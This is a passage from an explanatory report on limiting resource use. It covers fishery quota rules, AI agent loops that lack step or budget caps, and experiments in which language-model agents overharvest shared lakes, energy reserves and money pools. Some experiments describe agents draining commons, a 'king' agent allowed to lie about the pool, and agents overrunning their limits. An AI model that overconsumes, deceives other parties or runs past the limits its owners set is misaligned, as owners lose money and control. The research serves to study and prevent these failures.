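The earlier assessments measured the weight of spawning fish and the later ones measured how many eggs the stock could produce, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the direction is clear. The stock reached the original 20% target about 15 years early. The 3,000-tonne limit also affected the quota, which rose by exactly that amount between 2011 and 2014, in 2018 and in 2024. The commission phased in the first of these increases over three years, which was more cautious than the formula required.

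The procedure was not solely responsible for the recovery. The commission had already cut the quota by about 20% before adopting it, and some unusually good years for young tuna helped. We can't test how the stock would have fared if the commission had kept negotiating each quota. A formula also controls only the catch that boats report. In 2006 a review of Japanese markets suggested that large unreported catches had gone on for years, and no quota would have prevented that without better checks on landings.

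Even so, the tuna procedure avoids the two main weaknesses of the krill trigger. It uses recent measurements of the fish, and the members agreed on how the quota would change before they knew whether it would rise or fall. Its target for the stock works somewhat like a homeostatic objective, because the quota tends to rise when tuna are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. The boat operators have no such objective and would still gain by catching more.

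### Quotas from learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. A program can learn to set quotas this way from a simulated fish stock, without anyone giving it a harvest control rule.

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained an agent to manage a simulated fishery in *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions* (2021). Each year, the agent observed the size of the stock and chose a quota, and its reward was the harvest. For a simple fishery, mathematicians already know the best policy, which is to leave a fixed number of fish in the water and catch any above that number. The agent learned a policy that did almost as well.

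They then compared the agent's quotas with the history of Argentine hake, a stock that fell steeply between 1986 and 2014 while the catch declined only slowly. The agent would have set a quota below the actual catch every year. As the stock kept falling, the agent would have closed the fishery until the stock recovered.

An agent with an unbounded objective therefore stopped fishing altogether, even though it did not have enough fish. Its reward covered future harvests as well as the current one, so, like Clark's sole owner, it gained by leaving fish to breed.

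The hake comparison applies the agent's quotas to past years, when nobody actually fished to them. It takes each year's stock from the historical record, which reflects the real fleet's catches. If the agent's lower quotas had been in force from 1986, the stock might never have declined far enough to need a closure. But real hake may not behave like the simulated fish that the agent learned from.

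Later studies used more complicated fisheries. In *Pretty darn good control* (2023), Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues simulated three interacting species. Their agent did better than two conventional rules, one that leaves a fixed amount of fish and one that takes a fixed share. It had also learned to leave a certain amount of fish, but it adjusted that amount to the numbers of the other species. A person could write such a rule as a formula, so learned policies may help people find better formulas even if no authority ever lets an agent set a quota.

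*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings* (2024), by Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, compares standard harvest control rules with computer-optimised ones for walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, Canada. Walleye produce many surviving young only in occasional years, and managers cannot observe the whole stock. The study also tests whether knowing the average weight of the fish would improve decisions. Average weight is cheap to measure and gives a clue to the age of the stock. The same tonnage could be many young fish with years of growth ahead of them, or a few old ones.

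Choosing the reward is a political decision as well as a technical one. In *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022), Chapman, Scoville and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning systems can shift power between the people who use a resource, the authorities that govern it and private companies. People who depend on the fishery may have no say in what counts as a good outcome and no easy way to challenge the result. A harvest control rule also contains such choices, but it has only a few thresholds, which members of a commission can see and debate. The effect of the chosen reward is much harder to trace in a trained neural network.

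The krill dispute shows how much that choice would matter. An agent rewarded for the total catch over many years might keep the krill stock healthy and still send every boat to the Peninsula, because the penguins and whales there would not affect its reward. To include them in the reward, someone would have to decide how many tonnes of krill a penguin colony is worth, and the commission's members have not agreed even on how to divide 620,000 tonnes among four subareas.

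## Missing limits in the software of AI agents

Most AI agents run without anyone monitoring them, so their developers have to program them to track their resource use and stop at a limit. Some developers leave this out. In a fishery, officials do this job by keeping a running count of the catch and closing the fishery when the count reaches the quota.

### The loop and its exit

The program around an agent starts by sending a language model the user's task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command that runs code. The model replies with either text or a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the conversation history, and sends the whole history back to the model. This loop normally ends when the model replies without a tool call.

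The exit therefore depends on what the model writes. If the model keeps writing search requests, the loop continues. Hou and colleagues do not count such an exit as a limit, because nothing guarantees that the loop will reach it.

Each pass also tends to cost more than the one before, since the model has to read a longer history. If the task takes up 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text that model providers charge for) and each pass adds 1,000, the model reads 230,000 tokens in a run of 20 passes and 20.3 million in a run of 200. That is about 88 times as much reading for ten times as many passes, though providers often charge less for text the model has recently read.

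### Searching code for loops without limits

Many of these loops do not look like loops in the code because developers create them indirectly through agent frameworks, which are toolkits that supply the standard parts of an agent. In LangGraph, a developer lists the steps of a workflow and the connections between them, and a connection back to an earlier step makes a loop. In AutoGen, several agents take turns in a chat, and each message prompts the next. Hou and colleagues built their analysis tool, IAL-Scan, to recognise how eight such frameworks repeat work.

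For each project, the tool lists anything that can make the program repeat steps, the model and tool calls, any history that grows with each pass, and any limits. It uses these to map which steps can follow which, and looks for loops. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole loop. Suppose one agent may take up to 10 turns to write a report, and a second agent sends the report back until it approves a draft. The limit of 10 applies to each draft, not to the number of drafts, so the two agents could go on forever.

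This analysis found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 of the 6,549 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then screened out the ones that looked harmless, which left 74 alerts, and two of the researchers read the code behind each. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six cycles had a limit, but it was set where the tool could not detect it, such as in a framework's default of three iterations.

| What repeats | Confirmed failures | Projects |
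|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Turns in a chat between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to earlier ones | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Reruns by another agent, an evaluator or the program that runs the agent | 5 | 4 |

One of the retry failures is in LiteRAG, whose planner prompts a model for a plan. If the planner cannot parse the reply, or rejects the plan, it prompts the model again. It does not count its attempts, set a time limit or track the cost.

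A virtual assistant published by the chip maker NVIDIA has a similar fault. Its programmers wanted to handle the occasional empty reply, so when the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. Any proper reply ends the loop. But if something in the history is causing the empty replies, the program will keep adding the same message and making a longer, more expensive call each time. Like Knight Capital's router, it doesn't count how much it has already done. A limit of three attempts would fix it.

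Outsiders can trigger some of these loops on purpose. Hou and colleagues point out that a user who cannot change the code can still submit a document or request that makes the model's output unreadable or makes a tool return errors. Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up charges for model calls.

### What the count leaves out

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the sample. Some of them may never have had trouble, because a retry loop without a limit does no harm as long as the second attempt nearly always works.

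The true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. The researchers looked for missed failures by running two other AI-based searches and checking the extra alerts, but only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a suspicious cycle. The other 6,285 projects had no second check. GPT-5.5's screening also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same 340 cycles. A smaller model kept only 41.

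An agent can also waste money in a loop that has a limit, for instance by making 50 different but useless attempts to fix a bug when the limit is 100 passes. The survey left out this kind of waste, which could be much more common than missing limits.

### Settings that leave the stop to someone else

The count may be low partly because frameworks often provide a limit when the developer does not. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations and warns that turning it off may cause an infinite loop. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent passes its maximum number of turns. But developers cannot assume that a framework will provide a limit, since the AI SDK has an agent with no default step limit.

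In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) examined the settings files of 835 agents on GitHub. Many designs include a "terminate" tool, which the agent calls to declare that it has finished. Liu's checker found 483 files without one. In 300 of these, the agent used a framework that normally ends the run itself. Another 95 had only a cap on iterations to stop them, and the remaining 88 had no stop that the checker could find.

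Liu found six stopping mechanisms. One is a count of iterations, and another is a count of conversation rounds. The other four are a closing phrase in the model's output, a final step in a workflow chart, the framework's internal logic, and a ban on passing work to other agents. A developer cannot see how the framework's logic works by reading the settings file.

Some of the 88 agents may have a stop elsewhere in their code. Liu checked by hand 14 warnings about missing step settings, and in four cases the program's code or environment supplied the value. After adding rules for each framework, Liu estimated that fewer than 5% of the warnings about a missing stop were false.

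The 95 agents with only a cap will stop when they reach it, whether or not they have finished the task. In Liu's formal model, an agent with a cap of 20 steps and no way to signal that it is done uses all 20, even if the task needed fewer, and the program then stops it.

Liu also proved that an agent with a limit of *n* steps ends within *n* steps, and that its cost is at most *n* times that of the most expensive call. With 20 steps and a maximum of one cent per call, the agent costs at most 20 cents. The proof assumes that every call finishes, so a tool that hangs can still hold up the agent indefinitely unless it has a time limit. The cost guarantee also depends on a reliable estimate of the most expensive call, which is hard to make when the history grows with every pass.

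### Agents that do not notice they have finished

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong when stopping depends on the models. They ran seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, and human experts helped sort the failures into types.

In 12.4% of the failures, the agents did not recognise the conditions that should have ended their work, so they could carry on for no reason. In another 15.7%, they needlessly repeated completed steps, and in 6.2% they stopped before finishing the job. These are shares of the failures, not of all runs, so they do not show how often an agent overruns. The systems date from early 2025, and newer models may be better at detecting when a task is complete.

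Even so, the figures suggest that trying to prevent overruns by simply telling agents to stop sooner could make more of them quit too early. A step limit has the same drawback if the developer sets it too low. An independent test of the result can catch both overruns and early stops if the test is sound. In Anthropic's guide, for example, a second model checks whether a web page has scored 90.

### Reports of runaway bills

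Hou and colleagues showed that agents could run without limit. The best evidence that some have comes from users' complaints about the cost. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 such incidents from public bug reports on 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026.

One user of Anthropic's Claude Code reported spending $235 in four days because the program got stuck repeating compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can still read it. Anthropic fixed that bug within two days of the report. A second report of the same kind of loop referred to at least ten other reports, which users had filed between August and December 2025. The largest loss in the collection is about $2,150, spent unintentionally by a user of another project.

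These sums are small compared with Knight's $460 million, and most of the reports include no figure. But the users were often individuals paying their own bills, and the losses came from software they had expected to do a modest job.

Khan also sorted the incidents by cause, together with 47 related reports such as requests for a spending limit. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports, and were also the most common pattern in the code that Hou and colleagues examined. In 22 reports, users could not see the costs properly, and in 13 the problem was a growing history. A second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with Khan's grouping, so the ranking is rough.

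Agent software can produce a large bill without repeating anything. In one project, a component that monitored the agent could send up to two million tokens to a model in a single call, which a limit on the number of steps would not have prevented.

The collection can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their reports about costs and searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". A second search started from 20 popular projects and found relevant reports in 12, although only one person classified the reports. Khan also says that no overrun in the collection was prevented before a user had paid for it, but a prevented overrun would be unlikely to appear in a collection of overruns.

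### Limiting money instead of steps

A budget seems a better limit than a number of steps, since users care about the bill. Khan tested both by running the same retry loop in several frameworks with a cap of about half a cent. Step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen did not track spending, which in the worst case reached about 14 times the cap because some models write much longer replies than others.

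Tools that tracked spending did better, but they checked the total after each call, so they let through one call too many. Khan's program estimates the highest likely cost of a call beforehand and refuses the call if the remaining budget would not cover it. In these tests, neither this program nor a four-line counter that used the same estimate ever exceeded the cap, so most of the benefit came from checking before each call.

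Sharing a budget between agents is harder. Suppose two agents have $10 left between them and check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and makes a call costing $8, so together they spend $16. In Khan's test of this mistake, a counter that let agents check the balance at the same time overspent in all 30 runs, while one that made them take turns never did. Khan's program is written so that code with this mistake will not compile, so the programmer finds out before the agents spend anything.

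Khan's basic method of checking beforehand sets aside four to six times what a call really costs, so an agent may have to stop while it still has money for several more calls. Better estimates reduce the excess but can add a second or more to each call. The guarantee also fails for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on a reply's length may not cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

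A cap on turns can also waste the work an agent did before reaching it. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK who, when discussing agents that reach their maximum number of turns, admitted, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." An agent that stops at turn 50 with nothing to hand over has wasted its owner's money, which gives the owner a reason to raise the limit next time.

### Loops that developers leave running

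Some developers deliberately run coding agents in unattended loops. A program gives the agent a task, tests the result, and sends the agent back to work until the test passes, perhaps overnight. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends designing such loops instead of prompting the agent step by step. It also warns that a loop without limits will keep working on a problem it cannot solve until the money runs out, or take several consequential actions before anyone notices.

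The paper recommends four limits: a budget, a detector for lack of progress, a list of the states in which the loop may end, and human approval for anything irreversible. It also recommends never counting an error as success. This advice is based on reasoning about design, and the paper makes no empirical claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists similar stopping conditions for a working system: the agent has met the goal, reached its step limit, used up its budget or stopped making progress.

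The detector deals with a problem that the other exits handle badly. Suppose a test needs a password that the agent does not have. The agent can never pass, so with a limit of 50 attempts it will waste all 50. A rule that stops the loop after the same error three times in a row would limit the waste to three. But the rule would not stop an agent that produced a new error each time, and it might stop one that would have succeeded on its next attempt.

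More elaborate detectors compare the meaning of successive results. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop that can stop when its drafts no longer change much in meaning. The paper proves that the loop always ends, but the proof depends entirely on a maximum number of rounds, which no other signal can override. It is only a conjecture that drafts change less, on average, as the rounds go on. A detector of this kind may save money on a typical run, but the loop still needs a limit on rounds to guarantee that it stops.

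### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also give their models written rules about how far to go. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to limit the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. A model working with a high degree of autonomy is supposed to keep to a scope agreed with the user, including a time limit, which in this report's terms is a hard cap that the model has to apply to itself.

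Users rarely spell out the scope of a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Someone who asks an agent to "get the tests to pass" has not said whether that is worth $5 or $500, so the agent has to guess.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on accepting a stop from outside. If someone with the proper authority tries to halt an action or pause the model, Claude may object but should not use illegitimate means to prevent it. The constitution also asks Claude not to seek power without authorisation, which would presumably cover gathering money or computing capacity for later use. It encourages Claude to bring a process to an orderly close, or ask for a person's attention, if nobody seems to know it is still running.

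Neither company claims that its models always follow these rules. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution and promises to be open about the differences. It has some evidence that the document helps. Its Alignment Science blog reports that three kinds of training each made Claude less likely to misbehave in "honeypot" tests, which are designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The training used texts in line with the constitution, examples of good answers to hard questions, or a varied set of practice tasks. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

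Those tests do not measure whether an agent stops when it has done enough. A model could pass them all and still run a hundred needless searches. Experiments that track whether a model drifts from a set limit over a long run come closer to measuring this.

Even a model that followed the rules perfectly could not prevent every failure, because the surrounding program controls whether some loops continue. In NVIDIA's assistant, a model that detected the repeated message could end the loop by replying with any text. LiteRAG's planner, however, would reject a request to stop because it is not a valid plan, and would then call the model again.

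## Experiments in which language models must limit what they take

Even if the program around an agent stops it reliably, the model may take far too much before then. Researchers have tested for this by giving language models a resource to manage, such as a lake full of fish, and a good reason to limit what they take. A model that takes too much when it works alone has failed to limit itself. Several agents that share a supply can also ruin it by failing to coordinate, even if each would have managed it sensibly alone.

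In most of these experiments, the models read the rules and their rewards as text and reply with the amount they will take. Unlike the agents in tests of bounded rewards, they are not trained on the rewards.

### Keeping one level steady, then two

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave four tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the full history of its choices and rewards.

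In the simplest task, the model had to hold a level, *H*, near a target, *T*. It chose how many units, *a*, to consume, which raised the level by the same amount. Random changes then moved the level up or down, lowering it by one unit a step on average. The model earned *a* points for consuming. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, it also received a penalty of

−10 × |*H* − *T*|

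The model lost no points when the level was 8 units too high, but it lost 150 points when the level was 15 units too high. It had no way to lower the level, so after an overshoot it had to consume nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed the level well, including when they had to wait.

The next task had two levels, each with its own target of 100 and its own random changes. Neither level affected the other, so each model only had to do the same easy job twice. Yet both models often drove one level far past its target.

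In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, GPT-4o mini consumed 10 units of the second resource at step 10, when its level was already 10 units too high. From step 31 the model consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions it kept raising the amount by five until it reached 325. The second resource finished 10,978 units above its target. In all the steps that the paper prints, the same replies kept the first resource within 10 units of its target.

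The model gained nothing by this. Over the whole run it earned about 11,000 points for consuming the second resource, but the penalty for the last step alone was nearly 110,000. If it had then stopped consuming, the level would have taken roughly 11,000 steps to drift back.

Other runs went wrong later and more slowly. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then let the second rise to 227 above target.

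### Too much of one thing, or too little

Another task had no targets. The model could add up to 10 units a step to two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each total grew with its logarithm, so each further unit was worth less than the one before. The model also lost points if the totals drifted apart.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. It earned about 254 points for the units, compared with about 337 for an even split. The penalty for imbalance was much larger. In the last step, the model gained about one point for the units and lost 460 to the penalty.

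A hint in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini ended with totals of 125 and 1,105.

The remaining task was to harvest potatoes from a plot that could hold 20 and grew back faster the more it held. GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run it let the plot fill up and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, though it could have taken 5 every time without shrinking the crop. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, but in an earlier post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta noted that it did not empty the plot.

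### Possible causes

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations but do not claim to have confirmed any. One is that the models continued the pattern of their own earlier answers. After 50 steps, those answers make up most of the text that a model is continuing. If the last few were 15, 20 and 25, the obvious next answer is 30. This could explain both the potato harvest and the runaway consumption. It would be easy to test by hiding the earlier answers from the model, because the tasks can be done without them.

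A second explanation is that the models default to maximising when they are uncertain what to do. In reinforcement learning, more reward usually counts as better, and designers have to add any idea of "too much" separately. This could explain the overshoots, but not why a model would leave potatoes in the ground.

The third is that training may have combined different goals by adding them up, so that plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. If so, the models were applying a habit from training and ignoring the rewards they were shown, since adding up those rewards would have favoured balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that long, repetitive runs may push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, somewhat as boredom or fatigue affects people.

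They call the failures "runaway optimiser" behaviour, a name they adopted after a reader objected to their first choice, "utility monster". The new name fits the appearance of the runs better than their cause. GPT-4o mini's score got worse as its consumption rose, so an optimiser pursuing that score would have stopped. In this respect the model was more like a script with no stopping condition than an agent with an unbounded objective.

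It is also unclear how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose found them by reading through the logs and published examples without overall rates. Some runs went well throughout. The two models are much weaker than current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail this way today. They are more useful for designing tests, because the models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing, and a short test would have missed those failures.

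### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five copies of a language model in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Their simulation, GovSim, runs for 12 months. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double each month, up to the 100-tonne limit. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock never recovers.

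If the agents take 10 tonnes each, 50 tonnes remain and double to 100, so they can do the same every month. If they take 12 tonnes each, the first catch of 60 tonnes leaves 40, which double to 80. The second catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents can take only those last 40 tonnes, which brings their total to 160. At 10 tonnes each per month, they would have caught 600 tonnes over the year.

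Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake task and on two others with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a shared pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Groups of GPT-4o agents did best, lasting the full year in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo 40%. Most of the other models never lasted the year, and many used up the resource in the first month.

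These models are now old, but the follow-up tests are still useful because they examined why the groups failed. The researchers asked each model to choose a catch with no group to negotiate with, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. In the full simulation, they added one sentence telling each agent the largest catch that would not shrink the stock, and groups survived four months longer on average. Much of the problem was therefore that the models did not work out this limit themselves.

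Coordination also helped limit overuse. When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents running on the four most successful models from talking to each other, overuse rose by about 22%. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a catch at or below the sustainable level.

### Repeating the lake experiment

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated the lake task with most of the same models, running each three times. Each of these models passed or failed as it had before. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, lasted the full year in every run and caught nearly as many fish as possible.

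Each GPT-4o mini agent took 20 tonnes of fish in the first month, which emptied the lake. The agents had divided all the fish equally, though they could safely take only half. With the extra sentence about the limit, the same model lasted all 12 months and caught exactly the right amount.

Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent survived in every run. The GPT-4o mini agent overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others explained the problem. With two GPT-4o mini agents, only one run in three succeeded, and with three the lake was empty after a month. The agents make their first catch before they can talk, so persuasion helps only if enough fish are left afterward. A capable majority did not always save the group. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four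 months on average.

The most surprising result was that more models succeeded when the task was reversed. The agents shared a house where rubbish piled up, and each had to spend time and money removing it. Although the arithmetic was the same as for the lake, 8 of the 11 models kept the house habitable for the full 12 months in every run, compared with 3 of the 11 at the lake. Some groups also discussed a rota, which no group did when fishing.

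Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a human aversion to losses, or human habits of sharing chores, from their training text. Whatever the reason, models that emptied the lake could handle an equivalent problem when it was framed as a different story.

### Draining a shared battery

Several studies from 2026 use newer models. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues put four copies of a model in charge of four households that share an energy reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). It follows the same formula as Clark's fishery, so it refills fastest when it is half full.

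Each household needed 10 kWh a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, which left it 2.75 kWh short. Together, the four households needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. They could take less by switching off some appliances, or put some of their daytime surplus into the reserve. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not talk to one another.

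The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. They measured how far it fell, on average over 24 rounds, below the half-full level.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as it could supply the 11 kWh they needed. When it could not, they took too much anyway. At the slowest refill rate, the reserve ran dry or nearly dry in 29 of 30 runs. The agents themselves bore the consequences, because over 93% of the electricity they had to get from the grid came in the second half of the simulation.

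When the reserve was half full and in good condition, the households could have balanced it at the slowest rate if each had cut its use by less than half a kWh a night, or under 5%.

Selfishness does not explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what households would do if each cared only about its own supply. These households preserved the reserve if they valued the next round's electricity at 95% of this round's. At 90%, they drained the reserve whenever it was scarce. The models' reserves shrank much as they did in the 90% case, and Grok-4.3's followed almost the same path. Impatience was enough to use up the resource, as it was for Clark's sole owner.

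This comparison describes the outcome, not the models' reasoning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning, poor understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Having one agent run all four households would help distinguish these causes, since it would have nobody to coordinate with.

Asking the models to reason for longer gave mixed results. At the slowest refill rate, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but the other two models did not improve. The experiment used ten runs for each setting and a single set of instructions, so other wording could change the results.

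### Giving one agent the last word

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to separating restraint from coordination by giving one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

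In the basic game, the agents are equal, choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second version, one agent is a "boss" who chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

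| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A king does not have to guess what the others will take that round, so it can always leave enough for the pool to recover if they have left enough themselves. It also has a selfish reason to do so. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $20 and the pool recovers, so a king who does this every round earns $240 by the end. In one surviving run each, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient but selfish king would.

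GPT-4o mini did the opposite. As king, with the power to take the whole pool, it took an average of 96% of what remained, and the pool collapsed within a round or two. Yet it correctly answered all 50 separate questions in which Borah asked it for a sustainable amount to take. All the models also scored at least 92% on questions about whether to take everything now or earn more over several rounds.

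In the king game, the other agents often took more than their sustainable share too, perhaps because they expected the king to take whatever they left. Survival rates alone therefore don't measure how much of the damage came from the king and how much from the other agents.

GPT-4o mini's results also depended heavily on the rules. It emptied the lake in a month in Curvo and colleagues' experiment, but as one of four equals in Borah's game it lasted all 12 rounds in every run. Unlike the lake experiment, Borah's game pays agents for what they leave behind. Taking another $3 earns an agent only 25 cents more in that round and costs each of the others 75 cents.

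### Coordination trouble without any greed

Identical agents can fail together even when none of them tries to take too much. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to clear coloured balls from a table. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. The agents could not talk to each other and differed only in their titles, Leader and Follower.

The agents never finished when their replies had no randomness. They read the same scene, picked the same ball, and changed their choices in the same way after each clash. Adding randomness sometimes led them to pick different balls, but it made them worse at a second task in which both had to pick the same ball.

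Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out from the scene and its title how the team should divide the job. Compared with asking each agent to predict what the others would do, this raised the success rate across their tests from 71.1% to 99.6% and the total gain in GovSim from 207 to 400. The new instructions also lead each agent to think about how much of a shared resource is its own, which may simply make it take less, so the results do not prove that GovSim groups fail mainly through poor coordination.

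### Hundreds of agents that copy success

In larger groups, one agent's restraint hardly affects the supply. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for games of this kind. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code, so the researchers could run hundreds of agents without calling a model at every step. In half of the instructions, the researchers asked for a strategy that served the group, and in the other half, for one that served the agent itself.

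In the shared-resource game, each agent takes either a smaller amount or twice that amount. If everyone takes the smaller amount, the group uses half the stock, which then recovers completely. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, nothing is left for the remaining rounds.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and the type of instruction that earned more. When the agents played in groups of 4, the population ended up scoring 91% on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). In groups of 64, it scored 15%, and 81% of the users had settled on selfish instructions.

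An agent that switches to the larger amount doubles its catch whatever the size of its group, but the effect on the stock is greater in a small group. In a group of 4 the switch removes another eighth of the stock, which the agent will soon notice, while in a group of 64 it removes less than a hundredth. Cooperation also has a better chance of succeeding in small groups. If half the users choose cooperative instructions, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of 4 will consist entirely of cooperators, and these groups earn far more than the rest. A random group of 64 would practically never consist entirely of cooperators.

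Instructions to cooperate were not always enough, though. When all 64 agents used strategies that Gemini wrote to serve the group, they got only about half of the best result, while the cooperative strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size. Gemini's strategies generally held back less readily.

Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out a lot. Real users may stay with a familiar product even if another earns more, and real agents might negotiate or change their strategies during play. The figures also depended on how strong the tendency to copy was, but larger groups remained at greater risk.

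### Letting the agents pass laws

If agents cannot rely on one another's restraint, they could agree to a hard cap. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let groups of five agents do this in a version of the GovSim lake. The agents wrote laws as short programs that could limit catches, move food between agents or expel a member. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the simulation enforced every law that won a majority.

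Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and counted a run as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Expelled agents did not count as starving.

When the lake could supply 50 units a round, groups without laws succeeded in 52.5% of runs and groups with laws in 75%. The improvement is promising but could be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made.

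In the harshest version, the supply gradually fell to 28 units a round, enough for exactly four agents. No group without laws succeeded, and only 2.5% of groups with laws did. Across all versions of the lake, bills to expel an agent named in the preview made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these bills passed. Catch limits were the most common proposal, and 35.4% of them passed. So the agents could enforce a limit and had ideas for one that would work, but they would not vote for it when they could see who would lose out.

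In the harshest version, two changes each raised the success rate to 27.5%. The first let the agents reason for longer, and every group that succeeded this way did so by reducing its membership. The second gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, enough to cover a shortage of 7 units a round for 14 rounds. Ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with a reserve kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

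Rehm then kept a law the same but changed how it appeared to the voters. When the preview named the agent whom the law would expel immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the same law would expel someone only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects, 54.7% were in favour. About two-thirds of voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed version still noticed the expulsion and mentioned it in their written reasons, as did 80% of those who saw the full code instead. Among voters who saw the full code, 35.4% voted for the delayed version, compared with 4.2% when the preview named the agent.

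## Ways to specify an objective that can be satisfied

In most of these experiments, an agent gained by taking more in any one round, so restraint had to come from planning ahead or from a rule. A designer can also change what the agent aims for, or how it chooses between plans. Researchers have suggested choosing at random from the better ordinary actions, aiming for a range instead of a maximum, keeping several quantities near their targets, and penalizing the agent for effort or side effects.

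### Quantilizers

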